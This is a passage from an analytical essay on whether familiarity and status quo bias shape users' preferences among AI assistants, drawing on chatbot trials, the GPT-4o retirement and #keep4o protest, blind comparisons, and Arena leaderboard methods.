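| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't easily explain this pattern, because the non-personal group also used it every day for four weeks. People seem to have become more willing to confide in the assistant after doing that or something similar. If they found that it responded well, their change of preference need not be a bias.

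The trial had no group without AI, so the overall rise could include changes that would have happened anyway. The comparison between topics is more reliable, although the groups differed before the trial and the researchers had to adjust for this. They also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding those who missed too many tasks or surveys. People who disliked the daily chats may have been more likely to drop out. Exposure was also small. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and this changed little over the month, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the first report on this trial.

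Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human stranger, then talked for five minutes to whichever one the researchers randomly assigned. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

Most of this gap seems to come from the people who talked to a human stranger. Among them, the share preferring AI fell from 62 to 46 percent. The group sizes imply that 68 percent of those assigned to the AI had originally wanted an AI, so their preference barely changed. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions.

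Existing preferences affected the ratings too. People who had chosen the AI and then talked to it rated the conversation more highly than people who had chosen a human but got the AI. An automated judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. Everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human, so hopes and expectations could have influenced the ratings. Lasting differences between people who like AI and people who don't could have influenced them too.

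### The missing experiment

None of these trials shows whether using one assistant makes people prefer it to another. The clearest test would be to randomly assign people to an assistant, let them use it for weeks, and then have them compare it blind with a rival. We found no study that did this, though several came close.

Kirk and colleagues had people compare versions side by side only in a preliminary study, whose 297 participants had not spent weeks with any of the versions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 existing users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. People's views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot. On most measures, the gap between their views of the two widened in the second week, usually in favour of their own companion, and then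 narrowed.

This could mean that people carry expectations from one assistant to the next and need a few weeks to accept a new one. It could also mean that some people rate everything highly. Only 84 participants remained by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the new chatbot were more likely to leave, the gap would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Participants had also chosen their own companions and knew which chatbot was which.

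In *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots for eating disorder recovery, 26 people used two chatbots over ten days and then said which they preferred. The researchers found no significant link between how much people used the chatbots and which one they preferred. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and participants chose how much to use each one.

| Study | Assistant assigned at random? | Use before the judgement | What people judged |
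|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Yes | Up to four weeks | Their own version only |
| Kirk and colleagues, preliminary study | No single assistant | The same session | Several versions side by side |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Yes | Up to three weeks | Their own version, and AI against people |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | No single assistant | A short chat with each | Three unlabelled versions |
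| Hwang and colleagues | No | Their own companion, already in use | Their companion and a new chatbot, both known to them |
| *Collective Voice* | No single assistant | Ten days with both | Which of the two they preferred |

The existing trials don't settle what a blind test would find. If use creates loyalty, people who have spent a month with a warm model should choose warm answers more often than people who have spent it with a cold one. If the first group has tired of the warmth, it should choose warm answers less often than the second. The ratings from Kirk and colleagues weakly suggest the second result, but a participant who had come to like the cold model might still have abandoned it after one conversation with the warm one.

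## What did the replacement of GPT-4o show?

The longest trials of assigned assistants lasted four weeks. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The episode is a rare chance to see how people react when a company takes away a model they know well, but it was not an experiment. OpenAI changed the model, its tone and the choice of models all at once, so status quo bias is only one possible reason for the protest.

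### From default to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August as "the new default for all logged-in users" (*Model Release Notes*) and retired GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit.

Some of the early complaints about GPT-5 may have been about a technical fault rather than the model. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system that switched automatically between models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the day after the launch that the switcher had been out of action for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

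GPT-4o came back in two steps, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Plus subscribers could first reach it through a setting called "show legacy models". A few days later, it returned to the main model menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

OpenAI then tried to give its newer models some of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o. In October, Altman announced an upcoming version with a personality closer to GPT-4o's, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces. OpenAI later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it gave 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

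| Period | ChatGPT's default | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o | Most users, without having to choose it |
| Launch of GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Almost nobody, once GPT-5 had reached their account |
| The following weekend | GPT-5 | Plus subscribers who turned on "show legacy models" |
| Mid-August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | GPT-5, then its successors | Paying users who picked it from the menu |
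| After 13 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, then its successors | Nobody, in ordinary use |

### What the 0.1 percent figure measures

When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it said that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing the model each day. This is good evidence that few people still relied on it, but much weaker evidence about which model people liked better.

The announcement doesn't say which users make up the total. If the total is everyone who uses ChatGPT, it includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If, for example, 5 percent of users pay, then 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. A daily figure also undercounts people who valued the model for occasional jobs, since someone who used it every Sunday to write a story would count on only one day in seven.

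Paying users also had to choose GPT-4o over the default. Defaults have a large average effect in other kinds of choice, and many users may never have opened the menu. GPT-4o's earlier popularity is weak evidence that people preferred it, because most people got it by default until August 2025.

Choosing GPT-4o didn't guarantee an answer from it, either. In September 2025, as Wu recounts, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In October, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a version of GPT-5. People who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support therefore had less reason to select it, and those who had cancelled their subscriptions in anger could no longer do so.

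Even a tiny share of a large service can be a lot of people. For every 100 million users, 0.1 percent is 100,000.

### Blind comparisons

If GPT-4o's answers were better, people should have preferred them without knowing which model wrote them. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, tested this at its own expense. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on subjects that bring out a model's personality, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. The company randomly labelled the two models A and B, and both answered each prompt. The raters spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

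They preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with 9 percent tied. Leaving out the ties, GPT-4o won about 52.7 percent of roughly 774 votes. If the two models were really equally popular, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 774) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

GPT-4o's lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because some raters judged several conversations and one person's votes tend to be alike. Surge AI says in one place that the raters "slightly preferred" GPT-4o and in another that they showed a "clear preference", which is too strong a description of this result.

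Familiarity could have contributed to even this small lead. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default until that August, so many of the raters may have been used to its manner, though Surge AI did not report which assistants the raters used. If familiarity helped GPT-4o, people who had used neither model would have been more evenly divided. Such people would have favored GPT-4o by a wider margin if the raters were instead tired of its emojis and praise.

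An anonymous developer built a public website for the same comparison. Visitors chose between unlabelled answers over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, but it gave no totals.

These results are hard to interpret because visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to share the outcome. Individual results were also noisy. Someone who picked at random for ten rounds would favour one model or the other by at least seven to three about a third of the time. The developer had also told both models to write short answers without formatting, because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart, but this removed much of the persona that people said they missed.

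The type of prompt can also affect which model wins. *From Feelings to Metrics*, a 2026 paper on how people informally test models, compared GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.1 for several user profiles. For beginners and intermediate users, GPT-4o did better on standard benchmark prompts, but GPT-5.1 won much more often after the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each profile. Ordinary paraphrases mostly did not change which model came out ahead. So even a blind test may not give a single answer to which model people prefer.

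Users can split evenly between two models even when each of them strongly prefers one. One of Surge AI's raters felt that GPT-4o had responded like a friend who understood their mood, while another found its flattery unnecessary. If users are divided like this, replacing GPT-4o takes away the model that suits about half of them better, and they can have good reason to complain even though the average preference is close to zero.

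### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotional conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each model (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini), with the same ten user messages every time. An AI judge then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

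| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The three models' empathy scores did not differ significantly, but GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals.

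This is weak evidence that users were wrong about GPT-5. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 chat model that Surge AI tested. The instructions told every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in how warm the models are without that instruction. Most empathy scores were already close to the maximum. No human scored the replies for comparison. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool, and so has a commercial interest in showing that the tool reveals something users miss.

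People may also have been using "empathy" to mean something other than what the judge scored, which was how well a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings. A reply can do this and still sound stiff. Surge AI's human raters said more than half of both models' replies sounded robotic, but they said this less often about GPT-4o's.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered its best moments and overlooked its failures. Their data offer little support for this explanation. The models differed significantly in how much their crisis detection, reliability and overall scores varied, but the paper reports no such difference for empathy.

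The result for crisis detection is more useful, although human experts need to check it. A lonely user can tell whether a reply feels kind, but is much less likely to know whether the same model would miss signs that they were in danger. A sincere and stable preference for GPT-4o could therefore be a preference for the less safe model, even without status quo bias.

### What people wrote

Complaints rose after the replacement. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared posts from the 30 days before a major update with posts from the 30 days after it. The share of ChatGPT posts that were negative rose from 20 to 33 percent when GPT-5 arrived. The share for Replika had risen from 13 to 38 percent in February 2023, when the company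 abruptly removed erotic roleplay.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found a similar change in a separate analysis of Reddit posts. Around the launch of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Posts about OpenAI had been getting more negative for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, or about half a point a month, so the long-term trend can't explain the jump.

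A rise in negative posts after a launch doesn't by itself show that people miss the previous model. Negative posts rose even more, by 16 points, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had no large group of users who missed an older version. Many of the complaints were about errors and downtime, because demand far exceeded what the company could serve.

After GPT-5 arrived, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found more posts complaining about forced upgrades and removed features, and also about poor performance and inconsistent behaviour. Many of these complaints became less common after the release of GPT-5.1, though users seemed more calm than enthusiastic. This could be change aversion, a temporary fall in satisfaction that passes as people adjust. But complaints may also have fallen because OpenAI changed the model's tone and restored GPT-4o for subscribers, or because some of the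 unhappiest users left.

Two studies examined the #keep4o protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or unique personality, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

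Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 40 percent of the posts with enough content to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. These are the most common reasons among that group, and a post could count towards two of them:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
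| Interaction style or quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help or a shared history of work | 11.4% |

These percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini did the coding and the checks on its reliability are unfinished. So far, the checks cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts.

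In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days, nearly all from X, and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but it could also reflect who posted or differences in how the two models write Japanese. Whatever the cause, a study of English posts alone may miss much of the attachment.

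All these studies describe people who chose to post. Someone who liked GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to use #keep4o. The studies show what kinds of objection people had, but not how common those objections were among ChatGPT users.

### Warmth, work, choice and attachment

GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. OpenAI deliberately made it less effusive and reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent, according to VentureBeat. After the protest, the company said it was working on a warmer default that most users would find less "annoying" than GPT-4o, Search Engine Journal reported. The difference in warmth explains why so many people called GPT-5 cold, but it doesn't easily explain why some of them grieved, since blind raters were almost evenly divided between the models, even on the subjects where warmth should matter most.

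Broken workflows explain another part of the protest. One creative professional wrote that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to their business. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that other users said GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. OpenAI says some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming. These switching costs are a sound reason to object to a removal without warning.

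Lai found about twice as many posts about attachment as about work, though, and we would expect more about work if switching costs were the main cause. The protest also peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, six months after GPT-5 arrived. That timing is only weak evidence against switching costs, because subscribers who had gone back to GPT-4o had not needed to rebuild anything in the meantime.

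Losing the choice of model seems to have angered people in its own right. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom. Lai found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Among 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 51.6 percent used the language of rights. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

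The data don't fully support Lai's conclusion that the removal of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. People who say that a company took away their choice are likely to talk about rights anyway, since the two ideas are so close. Explicit complaints about lost choice were also uncommon. A word search found them in only 72 of the 1,482 posts, though it missed some.

Another problem with loss of choice as the main explanation is that users lost other models too, yet the large movement formed around GPT-4o. OpenAI removed several models in August 2025, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o. Some users did mourn other models, and one Reddit user described GPT-4.5 as their only friend. The larger reaction to GPT-4o must be partly because it had been the default and so had far more users, but something about the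 model or people's relationship with it probably mattered too.

Attachment fits this pattern better. One user, who had named their assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A warmer GPT-5 would not have solved the problem for this person, because it still would not have been Rui. Attachment could also explain why only 2.3 percent of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch. It also fits the larger rise in negative posts about Replika, which people use specifically for companionship, although Replika's users had also lost a feature they were paying for.

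A blind test would miss this kind of attachment, because a rater has no shared history with a model labelled only "Model A". The nearly even result therefore suggests that much of what attached users valued wasn't in the answers. It doesn't show that they were mistaken about what they valued. But attachment explains few of the complaints about coding, errors or lost work. And because the posts come from a select group, we can't say how many users felt attached.

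### What is left for status quo bias

Status quo bias could have added to any of these reasons. People who say that GPT-5 is worse may be judging it partly by how much it differs from GPT-4o. But each of the other reasons would lead to the same complaint, and none of the studies measured how much users would have liked GPT-4o if it had not been their current model.

People probably don't dislike new models in general. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that, across OpenAI's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 0.9 points and the share of negative posts fell by 0.5. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points, apparently because people liked the coding tool that became widely available with it. But a new release doesn't always take anything away from users, so people could welcome new models and still be too reluctant to give up old ones.

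By January 2026, status quo bias may even have been working against GPT-4o. Nearly half of the raters in Surge AI's blind test had preferred its answers in personal conversations, but hardly anyone was choosing it. Perhaps many subscribers would have liked it better but stayed with the new default. They may instead have preferred GPT-5.2, a later model than the one GPT-4o was compared with in the test, or used ChatGPT mostly for work.

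The reversal test gives another reason to suspect status quo bias. Some users called the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 unusable, and in August users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. Anyone who objected to both changes needs to explain why the level of warmth in between was right. They may have a good answer, since both changes were large, flattery is not the same as warmth, and people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found a moderately warm model the most engaging. Hardly anyone may have objected to both changes, however, because the people who disliked the flattery in April may have been glad to see GPT-4o go.

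## Can familiarity distort arena rankings?

Surge AI's blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced fewer than 800 decisive votes. Arena's main text ranking uses more than nine million votes, so random error affects it much less. But more votes don't remove a bias that many voters share, such as a preference for the style of an assistant they already use. We found no measurement of such a bias among Arena's voters. The leading models' scores are so close, though, that even a slight bias could change their order.

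### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models and then see the models' names. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that if a visitor continues the conversation, the site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. In its 2025 data, about 70 percent of votes were the first in their conversation, but one conversation ran to 118 votes.

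Some votes now come from people who began by talking to a model they had picked by name. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of these direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting votes from these battles in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In Arena's side-by-side mode, visitors pick two named models to compare, but those votes never count towards the ranking.

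New and leading models can appear more often than others. To compensate, the rating calculation gives less weight to each battle between models that appear often. Companies can also test unreleased models under codenames. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the public ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Arena estimates the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and reports them on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

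lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate)

A model that wins 60 percent of its votes against another is therefore about 70 points ahead. Since only the differences between scores matter, LMArena fixed one older model at 1,114 points for its 2025 analysis and scored all the others relative to it.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour longer answers, so a model can gain points by writing more. Arena corrects for this by adding extra terms to the rating formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described the method in 2024. With length as the only extra term, the formula is

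P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g × z)))

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

The software estimates g and the models' scores together from the votes. Because z is the difference in length divided by the total length, it depends on the answers' relative lengths. A 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

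Suppose g is 1, and A and B are equally good, but A writes 600 tokens for every 400 from B. Then z is 0.2 and A wins 55 percent of the votes. A would score about 35 points higher than B without the extra term, but the same as B with it. The software can separate length from quality because a model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If models generally win more often when their answers are longer than usual, g will be positive.

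Li and colleagues also controlled for the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. When they adjusted for all of these, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Adjusting for length can remove too much. A model that shows its reasoning on a hard question will write a longer answer, and probably a better one, so the adjustment may attribute to length some of the preference that is due to the reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with observational data.

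It can also remove part of a familiarity effect. If most voters use an assistant that makes a lot of lists, and have come to like lists as a result, the term for lists will absorb some of that preference. But it will also absorb any preference voters have for lists because they are useful, so it can't be used to separate the two.

Most of a familiarity effect would probably remain. Arena's terms don't cover jokes, sympathy or stock phrases, for example. Each term can also only represent a preference for more or less of a feature, but someone used to an assistant may want a particular amount. A voter whose assistant usually makes three bullet points might find both none and ten off-putting. A single value of g also can't represent the habits of different voters, because it gives only their average.

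### Can voters tell which model is answering?

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Arena uses a language model to find conversations in which the visitor tried to ask, and removes them from the ranking. These conversations accounted for less than 4 percent of votes when Arena strengthened this filter in July 2025.

An answer can still show its model's style when the model's name is hidden. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with the help of the arena's developers, found that software can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, found the same with newer methods. A person reading two answers may not notice the identifying details, because the software learns from many examples of each model's writing, which few voters have studied.

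We found no study that tested whether voters can recognise a model from its answers, but there are reasons to think some can. The developer of the public test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 found the two models' formatted answers too easy to tell apart. Someone who uses one assistant every day also has an easier task than the software, because they need to recognise only that assistant. And Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so a visitor who votes dozens of times gets practice at matching names to styles.

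Voters could favour a model without recognising it, simply because they have seen its style before. In that case, any model that wrote in the familiar style would benefit, including a rival that imitated it. If voters guess which model wrote a response, their opinion of the company behind it can also affect the vote.

### What a name or description can do

Experiments with imaginary AI help suggest that people can have high expectations of a system without any basis for them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human–Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. Participants who believed this expected to do better, and they still thought the AI had helped after they finished. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *AI enhances our performance, I have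 no doubt this one will do the same*, told some participants that an AI would make them worse at a letter-recognition task, but those participants still had high expectations.

The experiment closest to a chatbot comparison is *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023). All participants talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers told some that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

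None of these experiments compared brands. We found no study in which people judged identical answers under the names of two rival models, so we can't say how many votes a well-known name adds. The beer and cola examples suggest the number could be large, but people have often been loyal to a drink for decades.

Model names can affect Arena rankings only if voters can guess them. If one voter in ten could do so reliably, even a strong effect of names would change the overall result by only a tenth as much as it would if every voter knew them.

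### An advantage for the company already in the chat

The nearest thing to evidence of a familiarity effect in Arena's votes comes from battles that began as direct chats. Arena found that a model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same organisation as the model the user had been chatting with. For example, someone who had been talking to a Google model would be more likely than usual to vote for an unnamed Google model. Arena did not publish the size of this advantage.

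The voter may have got used to a style over the preceding few minutes. But they had also chosen which model to use, and may have picked a Google model because they already liked its writing, which would be taste rather than bias. Or the Google model's answer may have been better, because a model may be more capable of continuing a conversation that a closely related model started.

The 2025 data provide some support for this last explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash won less often in later rounds of a conversation than in the first, but the decline was smaller when the previous winning answer had come from another Gemini model. LMArena interprets this as a sign that Gemini models work better with text from their own family. However, those voters had just chosen a Gemini answer over a rival's, so they may simply have liked Gemini more.

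OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. When the previous winner was another OpenAI model, their win rates sometimes rose and sometimes fell in later rounds. If reading one company's style for a few minutes generally made people favour it, we would expect a more consistent advantage. The effect could still exist for some styles.

Arena now corrects for the advantage by adding another term to the rating formula, which applies when a model comes from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The term removes the advantage whatever its cause, so if some of it came from better answers, the correction also removes rating points that the model deserved.

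The correction also covers only the current chat. Someone who uses Claude at work all day and then starts a new battle on Arena has no earlier turns in that chat, so the correction doesn't adjust their vote.

### How many points could familiarity be worth?

Suppose two models are equally good, and 20 percent of voters are used to the style of one of them. These voters choose it 60 percent of the time, and everyone else splits evenly. Its win rate is

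0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%

which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(52/48), or about 14 points.

Both inputs are invented. The nearest measurement is the win rate of about 59 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for more typical answers, but typical text isn't the same as text in the style of a rater's own assistant. Other inputs give quite different results:

| Voters used to one model's style | They choose it 55% of the time | They choose it 60% of the time | They choose it 70% of the time |
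|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| 20% | 7 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| 40% | 14 points | 28 points | 56 points |

Even the smaller figures matter near the top of the ranking. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, according to Arena (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. A 14-point bonus would lift the fifteenth-placed model level with the fifth, and losing 14 points would drop the leader to third. There is no evidence that any of these models has such a bonus.

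The 14-point bonus would matter less to someone choosing a model. The leader was 34 points ahead of the fifteenth model, so it would win about 55 percent of votes between them, and most people would notice little difference. The bonus also would not hide a large gap. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, was 222 points behind the leader and would lose to it about 78 percent of the time.

Arena publishes margins of error, which reflect the limited number of votes but don't account for this kind of bias. In one version of the text ranking, whose scores differ slightly from those above, the top model had 3,309 votes and a margin of 13 points, while the sixth had 64,350 votes and a margin of 4. Arena also reports the best and worst rank each model could have within these margins. In the same version, the fifth model could have been anywhere from third to eleventh.

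For comparison, an effect of about 11 points has already been disputed in public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies gained an unfair advantage by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that the effect was minimal, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes correct scores that were high by chance. A familiarity bonus, by contrast, could last for as long as people kept using the model.

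### Why the votes can't reveal the bias

If every voter gives a model the same bonus for familiarity, the rating formula can't separate that bonus from quality. The votes depend only on the sum:

score = quality + familiarity bonus

Suppose model A scores 1,514 and models B and C both score 1,500. A may be slightly better than the others, or all three may be equally good and A may have a 14-point bonus from familiarity. In both cases, A should win 52 percent of its votes against each of the other two, and B and C should win equally often against each other. Any set of votes is therefore equally probable under both explanations.

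Statisticians call this an identification problem. Arena can separate the effect of length from that of the model because one model writes answers of many different lengths. It can also separate the effect of position, because each model sometimes appears on the left and sometimes on the right. In battles that began as direct chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. Familiarity with an assistant varies between voters, but the votes alone don't record which assistant each voter uses.

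In the 20 percent example, the size of the familiar model's bonus depends on its rival. The model gains 13.9 points against an equally good rival but only about 12.8 against one that is 200 points weaker, because most voters would have chosen it over the weaker model anyway. An analyst could in principle look for this difference, but it is only about one point, and any other disagreement among voters about which model is better could produce a similar one.

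Changes in a model's score over time don't settle the question either. A model that appears under a codename before its release has no regular users, although people may know an earlier version with a similar style. If its score rises after the release, people may be getting used to it, but the release can also change who votes and what they ask. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes, and warns that the score may shift. The private testing that Singh and colleagues describe would push the score down after release, since a company is more likely to release a version that was lucky in its early votes.

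A second ranking is a useful check on an arena ranking only if it does not depend on the same votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic evaluations that use reward models, based on millions of its users' preferences, to rank AI models (*Product Changelog*, 2026). If those users favour a familiar style, the reward models will probably learn to favour it too. The automatic ranking could then agree closely with the vote-based ranking even though both contain the same error.

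### When the bias cancels or reverses

Familiarity affects the score gap between two models only if more voters are used to one than to the other. If those voters all lean equally strongly, and the models are equally good, the result is

A's win rate = 50% + (share used to A − share used to B) × lean

where the lean is how far above 50 percent they choose their familiar model. If 20 percent of voters are used to A, 10 percent are used to B, and the lean is 10 percentage points, A wins 51 percent of the time. That is worth 7 points, the same as the gap between first and second place in November.

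Familiarity can help two popular models equally, giving both an advantage over a newcomer. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, but 20 percent of voters are used to A, another 20 percent are used to B, and nobody is used to C. A and B will correctly have the same score, but both will be 14 points ahead of C. So the leading companies' models could be in the right order among themselves while a new company's model is ranked too low.

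Any effect of familiarity on Arena's rankings depends on which assistants its voters use, and these may differ from the ones the public uses. Arena's *FAQ* describes its visitors as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Many of them may use several assistants, which would weaken any attachment to one style.

Arena itself may also make some styles more familiar to voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models whose weights are free to download together received less than a third. Their data ran from January 2024 to April 2025, and some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. Arena's weighting prevents a model from gaining points just because it appears in more battles, but it can't correct for any preference voters developed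 by reading more of that model's answers.

Familiarity could also count against a model. People who visit a site to compare AI models are probably more curious about new ones than most users are, and Arena advertises early access to models not yet available elsewhere. Regular visitors may also be tired of phrases they have read hundreds of times. If 20 percent of voters favour the familiar model by 60 to 40, 30 percent favour the unfamiliar one by the same margin, and the rest split evenly, the familiar model wins only 49 percent of the time and falls 7 points behind.

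The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to the possibility that people favour novelty, since participants found the warm versions of the model less engaging as the weeks passed. But they found the cold versions more engaging over the same period, so the effect of familiarity may depend on the style. If Arena's voters do favour novelty, a new model will start with an advantage and lose it as its style becomes common. Its score would then fall even though the model had not changed.

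## Can familiarity mislead release and retirement decisions?

Familiarity can affect a company's own product tests in more ways than it affects arena votes. People in a product test may be trying a replacement for the model they use every day, while arena voters keep their usual assistant whatever the result. A new model can look worse than it is because users haven't adjusted to it, or better because they haven't had time to tire of it.

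### How a product test works

In the simplest test, the company gives the new model to a random group of users, keeps another group on the current one, and compares the groups over the same weeks. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Novelty and Primacy* that holidays and rivals' launches affect both groups, so a difference between them must come from the change itself. Microsoft, where Sadeghi and colleagues worked, typically ran more than a thousand such experiments a month, each lasting a few weeks or months.

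In August 2024, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had tended to prefer in the company's tests, although it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. A company can therefore use preference tests to help choose a persona that nobody has fully described.

Usage figures, which companies also track in these tests, can mislead. A bug in Microsoft's Bing search engine once gave people very poor results, yet searches per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. An assistant that misunderstands requests could likewise receive more messages.

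### Change aversion and novelty

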